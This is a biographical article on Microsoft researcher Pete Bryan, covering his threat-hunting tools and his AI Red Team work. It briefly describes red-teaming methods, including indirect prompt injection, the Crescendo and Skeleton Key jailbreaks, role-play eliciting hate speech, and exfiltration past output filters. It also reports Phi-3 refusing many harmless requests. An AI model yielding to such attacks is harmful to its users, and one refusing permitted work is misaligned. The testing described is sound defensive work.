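# Pete Bryan: from Microsoft threat intelligence to the Microsoft AI Red Team

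## Who Pete Bryan is and what posts he has held

Pete Bryan, whose first name appears as Peter in some publications, is a security researcher at Microsoft. He spent the first part of his career defending computer networks by looking for intruders, investigating break-ins and writing rules to detect future ones. Around December 2023 he joined the Microsoft AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI models and products to find their faults. He was leading the team before the end of 2024, and by June 2026 he was its technical lead.

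Bryan's record is of interest mainly for his move from threat intelligence to AI red teaming. Testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour takes some knowledge of both machine learning and how attackers work, and few people start out with both. In January 2024 he and a colleague, Amanda Minnich, were guests on the Azure Security Podcast, a show about Microsoft's cloud security hosted by company employees. Minnich introduced herself as an applied machine learning researcher. Bryan said he came from cybersecurity research and was now examining AI systems in the same way.

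### What the jobs consist of

Threat intelligence is the study of who attackers are, whom they target, and which tools and techniques they reuse. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to read the email of a company's lawyers. An analyst might learn that this service usually steals a password with a fake login page, then sets the victim's mailbox to forward copies of everything to an outside address. An engineer can use that knowledge to write a detection, a rule that raises an alert whenever the pattern appears in the company's logs.

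Somebody then has to watch the alerts and decide which of them matter. This daily work is called security operations, and the people who do it work in a security operations centre, or SOC. Rules miss some intrusions, particularly when attackers change their habits. Threat hunting means searching the logs for signs of an intruder that no automatic alert has reported, such as a forwarding address added minutes after a login from an unfamiliar country. If the hunter finds an intruder, incident response begins, in which responders work out what the intruder reached, shut him out and repair the damage.

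All of this is defensive work. In red teaming, specialists attack their own organisation or a client, with permission, to test its defences. Minnich said on the podcast that in ordinary red teaming, the team imitates an advanced adversary such as a nation state, tries to avoid detection, and may spend several months on one engagement. In *AIRT Wrapped*, the slides for a 2024 conference talk, Bryan calls this kind of exercise double blind, which usually means that the defenders get no warning and the attackers get little inside information.

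AI red teaming borrowed the name but changed much of the practice. Minnich explained that at Microsoft, the people who built the product know about the test and answer questions while it runs. She compared it to a penetration test, an agreed attempt to break into a system to list its weaknesses. The testers play ordinary users as well as attackers, because a model can produce something harmful when nobody is trying to make it do so. They look for security breaches and for what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, such as bias, hate speech or dangerous instructions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which has Bryan among its 26 authors, describes AI red teaming as a practice for "probing the safety and security of generative AI systems".

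Bryan has worked in two Microsoft groups, one for defence and one for attack. The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC) tracks attackers and writes rules to detect them. SANS's *Thomas Griffith*, a profile of a colleague there, suggests that MSTIC usually tracks states and state-sponsored hackers, since their activity against Microsoft and its customers is Griffith's main focus.

The AI Red Team tests AI systems by attacking them. Microsoft (2025) dates its founding to 2018, as Minnich did on the podcast, while CSO's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) says the researcher Ram Shankar Siva Kumar launched it in 2019. The earlier year is probably right, since it comes from the company and a long-serving member of the team. In its first years the team mostly examined whether an attacker could steal from, corrupt or disable a machine learning system. With generative AI, it began to examine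 safety as well. According to CSO, the team remains separate from Microsoft's conventional red team, though the two now work closely together.

### Security operations and MSTIC

Two short, undated biographies cover the years before Bryan worked on AI. SANS's *Peter Bryan*, a profile from a company that trains security staff, describes him as a senior software engineer at MSTIC who researches new ways to detect threats and helps customers respond to incidents, and who previously worked in security analysis and incident response. InfoconDB's *Pete Bryan*, an entry in a database of security conference talks, describes him as a software developer at MSTIC who had worked in security operations, including posts in threat intelligence and threat hunting, and had designed processes and technology for security operations centres.

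Bryan seems to have done the operational work elsewhere before joining Microsoft to build tools for people doing the same work. But SANS says only that he held the earlier jobs before "this role", meaning the post at MSTIC, so some of them may also have been at Microsoft. "Software developer" and "senior software engineer" may be successive ranks, or a loose and an exact name for the same job. Either way, the job was partly programming, and its best-known product is MSTICPy, an open-source Python library for security investigations.

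He later led a team within MSTIC. According to BruCON, a Belgian security conference where he spoke in 2024, this was his previous post, and the team wrote detections for important attackers and their techniques. The detections went into Microsoft Defender, which looks for attacks on computers and accounts, and Microsoft Sentinel, a cloud service for collecting and searching security logs. On his own slides, Bryan wrote that he had led the "Sentinel Research Team". His entry in The Org, a business directory, lists him as manager of the "Sentinel Threat Research team". These are almost certainly the same post. No source gives the year it began.

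It is also uncertain when Bryan joined Microsoft, but he was there by the spring of 2020. In a Sentinel blog post marked as updated on 28 April 2020, Bryan (2020) was plainly writing as an employee when he referred to the growth in use of Microsoft Teams that "we had seen" as people began working from home. He may have joined two or more years earlier. His account on the company's public forum dates from 26 January 2018 and now has the word "Microsoft" beside his name, but customers and other outsiders can also open accounts there, and the label could have been added later.

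### Dating the move to the AI Red Team

No date has been published for Bryan's move to the AI Red Team, but it can be estimated from the podcast. Introducing himself, Bryan said that he had been on the team for "approximately one and a half months". Earlier in the episode, one of the hosts said she believed that Microsoft's AI Tour, a travelling series of events, would stop in New York the next day. Engel (2023) announced that event for 25 January 2024, so the episode was recorded on about 24 January. That fits its release on 29 January (Howard, Young and colleagues, 2024, *AI Red Teaming*).

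The evidence puts Bryan's first day around December 2023, but can't date it more exactly. Forty-five days before 24 January 2024 is 10 December, but by "approximately one and a half months" Bryan could have meant anything from five to eight weeks, which would put his first day between the end of November and about 20 December.

He said on the podcast that his new work, AI red teaming, is "so much broader" to someone from a classical security background, and that it calls for more varied skills and a different mindset. Minnich had been on the team for two and a half years by then.

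### Titles since 2024

Bryan rose quickly, and at BruCON, in the same year as the podcast, his slides listed him as "AI Red Team Lead". The organisers also wrote that he "leads Microsoft's AI Red Team", but speakers usually supply their own biographies, so both statements probably come from him.

The word "lead" may not mean that Bryan ran the whole team. Siva Kumar, who founded the group, still called it "my team" when he spoke to CSO in June 2026. Bryan may have run the day-to-day testing while Siva Kumar stayed in charge overall, or the arrangement may have changed between 2024 and 2026. No source sets out who reported to whom, but the record indicates that Bryan held a leading post on the team within about a year of joining it.

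The following year, Bryan's title included the word "research". In May, Lemos (2025), in *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk*, quoted him as principal AI security research lead for the team. "Principal" is a grade above "senior" at Microsoft. The article was about a classification of the ways AI agents fail. Bryan led that work, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

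Four descriptions of Bryan's role from 2026 differ slightly. The RSAC speaker list for the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry meeting, gives his title as principal AI security researcher, without "lead". Microsoft gave the conference dates as 22 to 26 March, in San Francisco. A separate conference speaker page, under the name Peter Bryan, adds that he is technical advisor to the AI Red Team. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, a blog post from the same spring, still lists him as principal AI security research lead. On 10 June, CSO called him the team's technical lead.

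Bryan's different titles are weak evidence that he moved away from managing people and towards giving technical advice. Companies often keep using old titles, and journalists shorten them. It is just as possible that his work hardly changed and people described it differently.

A technical advisor is normally a senior specialist who guides a group's technical decisions and need not manage its staff. Bryan's public activity in those months fits that description. He told CSO that testers have to try an AI system repeatedly and under varying conditions because it may behave differently from one attempt to the next. He and his colleague Daniel Jones also sat on the expert review board for agentic systems at OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community under a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance. Members of the AI Red Team helped review OWASP's list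 of the ten main risks in AI agents before it was published. The board seat is Bryan's only recorded position outside Microsoft so far.

| Date | Post or title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Years unknown, before the MSTIC posts | Security operations, threat intelligence, threat hunting and incident response; employers unknown | SANS; InfoconDB |
| By April 2020 | Writing for the Sentinel blog as a Microsoft employee | Bryan |
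| Undated, before December 2023 | Software developer or senior software engineer, MSTIC | InfoconDB; SANS |
| Undated, up to about December 2023 | Leader of the Sentinel research team | BruCON; Bryan's slides |
| About December 2023 | Joins the AI Red Team | Azure Security Podcast |
| 2024 | AI Red Team lead | BruCON; Bryan's slides |
| May 2025 | Principal AI security research lead | Lemos |
| March 2026 | Principal AI security researcher | RSAC speaker list |
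| March 2026 | Technical advisor to the AI Red Team | RSA Conference page for Peter Bryan |
| Spring 2026 | Principal AI security research lead; member of an OWASP expert review board | Microsoft |
| June 2026 | Technical lead of the AI Red Team | CSO |

CSO's is the most recent dated description of Bryan's post. No report of a change has surfaced in the six months since, which is mild evidence that he still holds the post, though Microsoft would not necessarily announce a change at his level.

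### Where the record is thin

None of the biographies names an employer before Microsoft or gives the year Bryan's career began. The Org credits him with "over eight years" of experience and lists him as AI Red Team lead, so the entry was written after he changed teams. Counting back eight years from any date between that change and now gives a start between about 2015 and 2018, but this is a rough estimate because "over eight years" is imprecise.

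The Org is also the only source for his education, a Bachelor of Science in computer science from Aston University in Birmingham, England. The degree is plausible, but the directory is a secondary source and its entry looks unfinished. The entry gives his title as "Research Manager" in the heading and "Research Lead" in the text, and it shows him with no team or direct reports. Until Bryan or the university confirms the degree, it is best described as reported.

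Bryan appears under both Pete and Peter. SANS heads its profile "Peter Bryan" and calls him Pete in the first sentence, and the RSA Conference used both forms in the same year with the same title. BruCON's biography shows that the MSTIC engineer and the AI tester are the same man, since it places the AI Red Team, MSTIC and MSTICPy in one career. Work by a Pete or Peter Bryan elsewhere in the security field needs a similar link to Microsoft before it can be attributed to him.

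## Threat hunting and notebook tools at MSTIC

Bryan was officially a software engineer at MSTIC, but in a mid-2021 episode of the Azure Security Podcast he called himself more of a security analyst or researcher. He also said he had been at Microsoft for nearly five years, so he probably joined in the second half of 2016. He started as a security engineer at Skype, which Microsoft owned, then held some customer-facing jobs, and by the time of the episode had spent "a couple of years" at MSTIC. His public work from that period is mostly the MSTICPy library and posts that teach customers to hunt for threats in their own logs.

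### Hunting in Microsoft Teams

On 30 March 2020, as offices moved to remote work, Bryan (2020) explained in *Protecting your Teams with Azure Sentinel* how to look for intruders in Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting program. Teams had gained 12 million daily users in a week and now had more than 44 million. Companies were using it to share files and handle emergencies, which made a stolen account more useful to an attacker.

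Bryan's method starts with collecting logs of what people did in Teams. Office 365 could record this activity, but at the time customers had to turn the recording on and use a small program to copy the entries into Sentinel at regular intervals. Bryan gave instructions for a simple version of the program, suited to small or test systems, and pointed large organisations to a cheaper one built by other Microsoft staff. An official connector has since replaced both.

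The audit log covers all of Office 365, and many of its fields have nothing to do with Teams, so Bryan supplied a parser, a short saved query that keeps only the Teams entries and a few useful fields, such as the time, action, user and team. Hunters could then run their other queries on this smaller table.

To write the queries, Bryan started from something an intruder might do and worked out what trace it would leave. An intruder might add an outside account to a team, copy the files and then remove the account to hide the theft, so one query looks for accounts added and removed within an hour. Another looks for a user who deletes more than three teams in a day, as a saboteur might. Bryan labelled each query with the matching entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

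One of the queries concerns ownership. People usually own the teams they create for their own projects, so few of them own many. An account that suddenly becomes owner of a large number may belong to an intruder who is collecting access. Bryan's query takes the past day's entries, keeps those in which somebody became an owner, counts the different teams for each person, and flags anyone with more than three. This is how it would treat one day at an invented company:

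| Account | What happened | Times promoted to owner | Different teams | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, project manager | She joins two projects as joint lead | 2 | 2 | No |
| Daniel, department head | He covers for a colleague on leave | 3 | 3 | No |
| Sam, trainee | A colleague keeps promoting and demoting him in one team while testing the settings | 5 | 1 | No |
| Ines, IT administrator | She takes over the teams of an employee who has left | 6 | 6 | Yes |
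| Leo, accounts clerk | An intruder who controls his account and an administrator's promotes him in the legal, payroll and board teams, among others | 5 | 5 | Yes |

The results give a name, some times and a list of teams, so Ines, who was only doing her job, looks much the same as Leo. Bryan warned that many of his queries "are likely to return legitimate activity as well as potentially malicious activity", and offered them as a guide for hunting. He suggested turning a query into an automatic alert only once a security team was confident in its results.

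To tell the two cases apart, a hunter needs other evidence. One of Bryan's examples combines the ownership query with sign-in records. It looks for accounts with at least five failed sign-ins to the Azure portal from two or more internet addresses, or at least 20 failures in all, and then checks whether any of them became a team owner. If Leo's account had 30 failures overnight and Ines's had none, the hunter would call Leo first.

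A fixed threshold also misses some intruders, such as one who takes over three teams a day. Bryan put the threshold and the time window at the top of the query so that hunters could change them, but a threshold low enough to catch that intruder would also flag Daniel.

### Zoom, and a query with fewer false alarms

Four weeks later, on 28 April, *Monitoring Zoom with Azure Sentinel* (Bryan, 2020) applied the same method to a competitor's product. Bryan separated detections from hunting queries, which are more prone to false alarms. One detection looks for an administrator turning off meeting encryption. One hunting query looks for meeting-room equipment whose processor is unusually busy, because MSTIC had seen attackers break into such devices to get a foothold in a network. Bryan listed a search for links posted in many chat channels as a detection, but suggested that readers might first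 use it for hunting.

He also recommended reviewing each query before using it, and some of the printed code does contain mistakes. According to a comment in the code, the Teams query for new bots should find add-ons "never seen before", but it returns ones that are already on its list of known add-ons. The Zoom query for unfamiliar time zones has the same error.

Bryan returned to Teams on 26 October with Tom McElroy, a MSTIC colleague whom SANS describes on its *SEC595* course page as leading a team of analysts in Europe who counter state-backed attackers. *Expanding Microsoft Teams Log Data in Azure Sentinel* (McElroy and Bryan, 2020) showed how to trace files shared in Teams and find which calls a suspect account had joined. Its main example dealt with false alarms. Security teams often look for sign-ins from unusual places, but these sign-ins had become common because employees were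 connecting from home.

Their query first counts how often each user has signed in from each internet address over 30 days. It then compares the most-used address with the least-used one:

difference = (most − least) ÷ most × 100

Someone with 200 sign-ins from home and four from another address scores 98%, above the 95% cutoff. The query then checks that the person has signed in from at least two countries, and that the rare address's country accounts for under 10% of the organisation's Teams sign-ins. Finally, it looks for an administrative action, such as adding a member or installing an app, within an hour of the odd sign-in.

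An employee who checks her messages on holiday might meet the first three conditions, but she is much less likely to add members to teams. McElroy and Bryan considered the full query accurate enough to publish as a detection. They also pointed out that adding conditions can eventually make a query miss real attacks. This one would miss an intruder who signed in from the victim's own country or waited two hours before acting.

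### Following an address through MSTICPy

An investigation may need dozens of queries, each depending on the results of the last. Many analysts keep this work in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines text, runnable code and its results. The MSTICPy library provides ready-made functions for the common steps. Its documentation, Microsoft's *MSTIC Jupyter and Python Security Tools*, describes how the library gathers, enriches, analyses and displays security data.

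Suppose someone signs in to an accountant's email from 203.0.113.50, an IP address that nobody at the company recognises. The analyst first searches the logs for every record of that address. MSTICPy has built-in queries that need only the address and the dates, and it can search Sentinel, Microsoft Defender and competing products such as Splunk. It returns the results as a pandas DataFrame, a standard Python table. Almost every function in the library takes and returns DataFrames, so she can pass the results of one step straight to the next.

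She then adds outside information, a step analysts call enrichment. MSTICPy can check the address with several threat intelligence services at once, including VirusTotal and IBM X-Force, and estimate its location. If two services link the address to password theft, and it appears to be in a country where the company has no staff, it becomes more suspicious. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the accountant may be travelling, or an innocent customer may now have an address that a criminal once used.

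So the analyst looks at what happened after the sign-in. One function groups an account's actions into sessions and picks out unusual sequences. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who sets a rule to forward someone's mail, on the library's download page. Another function looks for unusual volumes of activity, allowing for normal daily and weekly patterns. If the accountant's session consists of a sign-in, a new forwarding rule and 400 opened messages at three in the morning, the analyst has good reason to lock the account.

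Finally, she needs to see the order of events and how far the intruder got. A timeline puts the sign-in, the forwarding rule and any later alerts on one zoomable chart. If the intruder also reached the accountant's computer, a process tree shows which program started which. A Word document that launched a command-line tool, for example, would stand out. Attackers often disguise their commands by encoding them, sometimes several times, and MSTICPy can decode them.

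Most of this code began inside individual notebooks. Ian Hellen, a MSTIC colleague of Bryan's, explained in *msticpy* (2019), his introduction to the library, that he had tidied and repackaged the code to make notebooks easier to read and quicker to write. Long blocks of code hid the findings, put off readers who did not program, and were hard to reuse. With the code in a library, developers could test and document each function once, and analysts no longer had to search old notebooks for code to copy.

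Bryan said on the podcast that another reason for building the tools in Python was that data scientists and machine learning researchers use it heavily, so an analyst with MSTICPy can also use the tools those communities have built. He said that MSTIC used a very similar set of tools for its own investigations, under another name and fitted to its own procedures. Customers were therefore getting methods that came from the team's daily work.

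### From preview to version 3

MSTICPy's public code repository dates from 21 February 2019, and its first release from 7 March, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. When Hellen introduced the library on the Sentinel blog that June, he called it an early preview and warned of bugs.

Hellen announced version 1.0 on 19 April 2021. The release notes, which Safety CLI reproduces, describe it as the end of the beta period.

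In January 2022 MSTIC held its first hackathon for the library, a month-long event inviting outsiders to add features. Microsoft (2022) credited Florian Bracq, of the insurer AXA, with connections to two more security products. Another contributor, Nicolas Bareil, extended the process trees to data from Sysmon, a Windows logging tool. Bracq also inspired a reorganisation of the code, which had grown with little planning. The reorganisation became part of version 2.0 later that year.

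The library is still in active use and development. By September 2025 it had 1,891 stars on GitHub, which are roughly bookmarks, and Ecosyste.ms counted about 43,000 downloads a month. Many downloads of this kind are automated, so the number of people using it is probably much smaller.

Version 3.0.0 followed in about April 2026. According to Microsoft's *MSTICPy 3.0.0 Release*, the release added support for newer versions of Python and for another log service, and removed the components for AI agents. A contributor had used these components in 2024 to build an assistant that answered questions about the documentation. Within weeks, Microsoft released 3.0.1, which stops a malicious archive from writing files outside the intended folder. The newest version on the download page is 3.0.2.

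### Who deserves the credit

Hellen has the strongest claim to be MSTICPy's original author. He wrote the 2019 introduction in the first person, including a complaint about fixing his own coding warnings, and his GitHub profile describes him as "MSTICPy author/maintainer". Bryan's GitHub profile describes him only as a maintainer of MSTICPy and a related package, MSTICNb, but his BruCON biography calls him "co-author and maintainer".

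The two descriptions of Bryan are compatible. He told the podcast in 2021 that MSTICPy was "very much my baby" and that he had worked on it for a couple of years, so he was involved from about the time of its first release. According to an identical sentence in their InfoconDB biographies, Bryan and Hellen each spent most of their time building and maintaining the library. When Hellen announced version 1.0, he thanked Bryan and their colleague Ashwin Patil in a message preserved on *MSTICPy*, a web page of resources about the library.

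Hellen appears to have been the main programmer, though the available coding record is incomplete. Of the 117 pull requests (proposed code changes) submitted by people rather than software, Hellen made 49, Bracq 15, Bryan six and Patil two, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / microsoft / msticpy issue stats*. Bryan also opened ten issues (bug reports or feature requests), more than anyone except Hellen.

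These totals cover only part of the project's history. The index contains 231 items, but GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, which had passed 790 by late 2024. If most of the indexed items date from after Bryan's busiest years, the totals understate his share. Pull requests also vary greatly in size and don't record the time he spent on design or on helping users. A full count of accepted changes by author would be better evidence, but no one has published one.

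Release notes copied by Safety CLI list Bryan and Ryan Cobb as co-authors of a component that retrieves information about a company's Azure resources. Another set on Safety CLI credits Bryan with new features for working with Sentinel. He later connected MSTICPy to two more threat intelligence services, IPQualityScore and BinaryEdge, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of msticpy*. An analyst could use either service in the enrichment step to learn more about a suspicious address.

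The BinaryEdge addition also shows that Bryan still contributed to the project after joining the AI Red Team around December 2023. Its GitHub number places it after changes from February 2024, and a copy of Microsoft's *MSTICPy Version 2.0* stored that September already lists the release that contained it. His role seems to have shrunk since then. The notes for version 3.0.0 do not mention him. They thank Hellen, who was responsible for core maintenance, as well as Bracq and a contributor named Julien.

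## Work on the AI Red Team

The team that Bryan joined around December 2023 was growing fast. Minnich told the Azure Security Podcast a few weeks later that it was perhaps seven times as large as a year and a half earlier. In the early years, she said, an engagement lasted three or four months, which left time to study an unfamiliar model and do some research on it. The team also had to persuade people that AI security needed its own specialists, but few needed persuading once language models became popular. By January 2024, an operation took two to three weeks, and the team was testing products before release instead of models already in use.

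In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a story on Microsoft's news site, Susanna Ray (2024) reported that Siva Kumar had first staffed the red team with cybersecurity experts. Meanwhile, another Microsoft researcher, Forough Poursabzi, was leading studies of whether generative AI could do harm even without an attacker. The two groups joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. By July 2024, the members spoke 17 languages between them.

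### How an operation runs

The team begins an operation by deciding what to test. Bryan said on the podcast that trying to cover everything is "a pretty massive task", and advised testers to concentrate on their product's main risks. The team then writes a test plan of scenarios to try and shares it with the people building the product.

For a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holidays and sick pay, the plan might include a worried employee who gets bad advice, a nosy one who asks about a colleague's illness, and an outsider who hides instructions in a document that the chatbot reads. The testers would type questions into the chat window and check the answers. They would also attack the website around the chatbot with the usual methods. Bryan stressed that a language model does not replace ordinary security controls and can give attackers new ways to reach old weaknesses.

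Product teams know when the AI Red Team is testing their products, so the testers report findings as they go, whereas a classical red team may spend months trying to stay hidden. The testers leave the repairs to others. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* in July 2025, Victoria (Tori) Westerhoff of the AI Red Team compared her team to an indicator light on a car. The mechanics are the product developers and the security staff who build defences for many products at once. A measurement team works between the red team and the mechanics and, according to Ray, determines how serious a problem is.

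Bryan said the findings also reach the people who decide how much risk Microsoft will accept. The team is not part of any product group, so it has less reason to go easy on a product that is due for launch. Minnich called the team part of the company's shipping process, but neither she nor Bryan said whether it could stop a release.

She also said the testers mostly worked with closed models, whose internal numbers, or weights, they could not examine. As a result, they could see that a model had misbehaved but often not why, which made it harder to fix a whole class of problems.

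### Testing at scale with PyRIT

Much of an operation is repetitive. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a security company, told CSO that the same attack on an AI system might work only once in 100 attempts. At that rate, if each attempt is independent, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. Reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts, which is tedious to do by hand.

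The team automates this work with PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit. Minnich said that on some operations it sent tens of thousands of prompts to a model and scored the replies. It began as a set of one-off scripts, according to Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, who divide it into six parts:

- **Datasets** supply the requests to try.
- **Converters** alter them, for example by translating them or turning them into Morse code.
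- **Targets** carry them to the system under test.
- **Scorers** judge the replies, using fixed rules or another AI model.
- **Memory** keeps the original request, the altered version and the reply.
- **Orchestrators** run the other parts in order, and can have a second model continue the conversation as the attacker.

In a demonstration, Lopez Munoz and colleagues tested PyRIT on Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password through ten increasingly difficult levels. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four levels. The result is modest, and Gandalf was at a disadvantage because it kept no record of earlier exchanges, while PyRIT kept one and used it to adjust its next attempt.

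Microsoft released PyRIT to the public in February 2024 because Counterfit, its 2021 tool for older machine learning systems, did not suit generative AI (Microsoft, 2024). The company presented PyRIT as an aid to manual testing, not a replacement. People still have to check the scoring, for example.

Bryan is listed fifteenth among the PyRIT paper's 20 authors. The project resembles MSTICPy, but he did not start it. According to his RSA Conference speaker biography, Gary Lopez created PyRIT. The team was already using it about six weeks after Bryan joined. Lopez has since left Microsoft to found Tinycode.

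PyRIT is now used outside the team that made it. Microsoft has built it into the AI Red Teaming Agent, a testing service for customers (Microsoft, 2025). *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that PyRIT has reached version 1.0.0 and had about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September 2026. The number of users is probably much lower, as with MSTICPy.

### The BruCON talk and the Phi-3 models

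In his 2024 BruCON talk, *AIRT Wrapped*, Bryan presented the team's year in the style of a music app's annual summary. The team had tested about 100 systems, made hundreds of findings and doubled in size. Its "favourite" attack was indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or other material that an AI assistant will read.

Bryan divided AI red teaming into three kinds. "Full stack" testing covers everything from the application down to its storage and servers, and relies on traditional security skills. "Adversarial ML" uses attack methods from machine learning research. "Prompt injection" deals with a system's inputs and outputs and draws on the widest range of skills. He used the term more broadly than usual, since this kind of testing is mostly about responsible AI harms.

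One of Bryan's conclusions was that "filters only get you so far". A filter is a separate program that blocks forbidden requests or answers. In one of his examples, a filter inspects a chatbot's answers, but the chatbot can also run code, so private data can leave the company without appearing in an answer.

He also concluded that "safety training is brittle", referring to the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. His slides covered two general ways round it that Microsoft had described that year. Crescendo leads a model towards forbidden material gradually, over several exchanges, and Skeleton Key gets it to loosen its own rules.

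The team tested Phi-3, a family of small language models released in April 2024. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) lists Bryan among the AI Red Team's contributors but does not credit him with any particular part. The developers gave the models safety training and passed the most promising versions to the red team. Its testers acted both as users who simply ask for harmful content and as users who know some common tricks for getting it. The developers then used the findings to prepare more training data, and repeated the cycle several times.

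The finished models produced 75% less harmful content on average than versions without the safety work when tested on the red team's own prompts. But the developers had been fixing problems that the same team found, so the figure is better evidence that those fixes worked than that the models would handle new problems. When the team tested a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, it usually refused direct requests and withstood well-known tricks. Role-playing over several exchanges still got it to produce hate speech, fake news, and violent and sexual content in all four languages.

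Safety training can also make a model less useful. On one test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of harmful requests but also 26.4% of harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79% of harmful requests and 12.4% of harmless ones.

### Lessons from 100 products

The team's broadest account of its work is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, published in January 2025. Bullwinkel is its first author and Bryan one of many, so its conclusions are the team's rather than Bryan's in particular. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that the team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024. Applications and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*.

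These totals do not quite match the team's other figures. Lopez Munoz and colleagues wrote in the same month that the team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, and Bryan counted about 100 systems in one year. Lopez Munoz and colleagues most likely counted products as operations, since one operation can cover several products. Bryan's figure would also mean that most of the testing was very recent, which is plausible for a team that had just doubled in size.

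Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every finding under five headings. One of their cases concerns an image generator that received a request for a secretary talking to a boss, with no mention of either person's sex:

| Heading | What it records | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| System | What the team tested | An image generator |
| Actor | Who caused the problem, on purpose or not | An ordinary user |
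| Techniques | What the actor did | Made a neutral request |
| Weakness | The fault that allowed it | Bias in the model |
| Impact | The resulting harm | Pictures that showed the secretary as a woman and the boss as a man |

The picture could reinforce a stereotype even though no one attacked anything. A scheme that recorded only attackers could not record this case.

The first of their eight lessons is to know what a system can do and where people will use it. Microsoft's summary of the paper gives the example of a model that invents facts, which matters far more when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story. The second lesson is that simple attacks often work, so testers should not spend all their time on elaborate ones. The third is that red teaming differs from benchmarking, because a benchmark measures known problems with a fixed set of questions, while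 red teamers look for harms that nobody has listed yet.

The fourth lesson is that automation lets a team test more, and the fifth is that people must still choose which risks to test and judge the results, especially in medicine or an unfamiliar culture. The sixth is that responsible AI harms are common but hard to measure. The seventh is that language models bring new security risks and worsen existing ones. In one case, an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program, left an AI video service open to a well-known attack on its server. The last lesson is that securing AI will never be complete.

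### Bryan's colleagues

Ray described Siva Kumar as the team's leader in July 2024. A year later Westerhoff, a principal director, was leading all the team's safety and security operations. If Bryan had once run the day-to-day testing, he had probably handed it over by then.

Minnich, the second author of both the PyRIT and *Lessons* papers, moderated content at Twitter before joining Microsoft. She said on the podcast that much of her work on harmful AI output felt familiar. Bullwinkel is a researcher who studies how models behave under attack, according to Microsoft's *Blake Bullwinkel posts*. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, is the last author of *Lessons* and helped develop Crescendo. He is not one of the team's regular testers.

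### Outside criticism and the team's answer

Some outside researchers doubt that it means much when a company says it has "red teamed" a product. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six public cases, including Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat. The goals, testers and resources varied widely, and there was no standard way to report results. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour found, and Bing Chat's was not one of them. Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might do useful work in private, but argued that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) similarly objects that companies use the term to reassure the public even though its meaning "remains fuzzy".

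*Lessons* partly answers this by defining the team's terms and describing real cases. But Microsoft chose the cases, and they do not show how many of the team's hundreds of findings led to fixes.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object that testers concentrate on models and neglect the products, people and organisations around them. They also think testing starts too late, and that red teamers should question a project from its inception, when its planners can still ask whether they need AI at all, until its retirement.

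The first objection doesn't apply well to Microsoft's team. About three-quarters of the products in *Lessons* were not bare models, and Siva Kumar wrote in a column for SC Media that "traditional security exploits still rule". However, the team does less to study a product's wider effects on society, and two or three weeks is little time to do so.

Microsoft acknowledged in *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) that the costliest safety failures usually begin as design mistakes, and that the system is largely built by the time a red team finds them. It released two free tools that May. Clarity asks engineers about their plans before they write any code. RAMPART builds on PyRIT and turns a red team's findings into tests that developers can run whenever they change an AI agent. Bashir Partovi led the work on RAMPART, and Microsoft thanked Bryan for comments on the announcement or the tools.

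RAMPART can repeat a test many times, as Bryan recommends for AI systems, and developers decide how often the agent must pass. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. That threshold might be enough for an agent that suggests meeting times, but an agent that exposed private files in a fifth of its runs would be unacceptable.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave Microsoft credit for its internal red team but not for external red teaming, because the company had not made clear whether outside experts had tested its models.

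In July 2026, Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). He wrote that no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that the work now needs. Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents for research of their own choosing, without requiring anyone to test a Microsoft product. One of them, the Alignment Research Group at New York University, received $25,000, according to NYU (2026). In a second part of EXTRA, Microsoft is assembling outside specialists to take part in the red team's own operations, which answers the criticism more directly.

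The team now also looks for signs that people could lose control of an AI system, according to Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*, a digest of a March 2026 magazine story. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes a project with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that draws on the team's research. The partners plan to develop shared data and methods for testing advanced AI, so that different testers can reproduce one another's results.

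## His writing and public views on AI risk

Bryan has published little about AI under his name alone, and in his BruCON talk he mostly reported his team's findings. He has given his own opinions mainly in interviews, the earliest on the Azure Security Podcast in January 2024.

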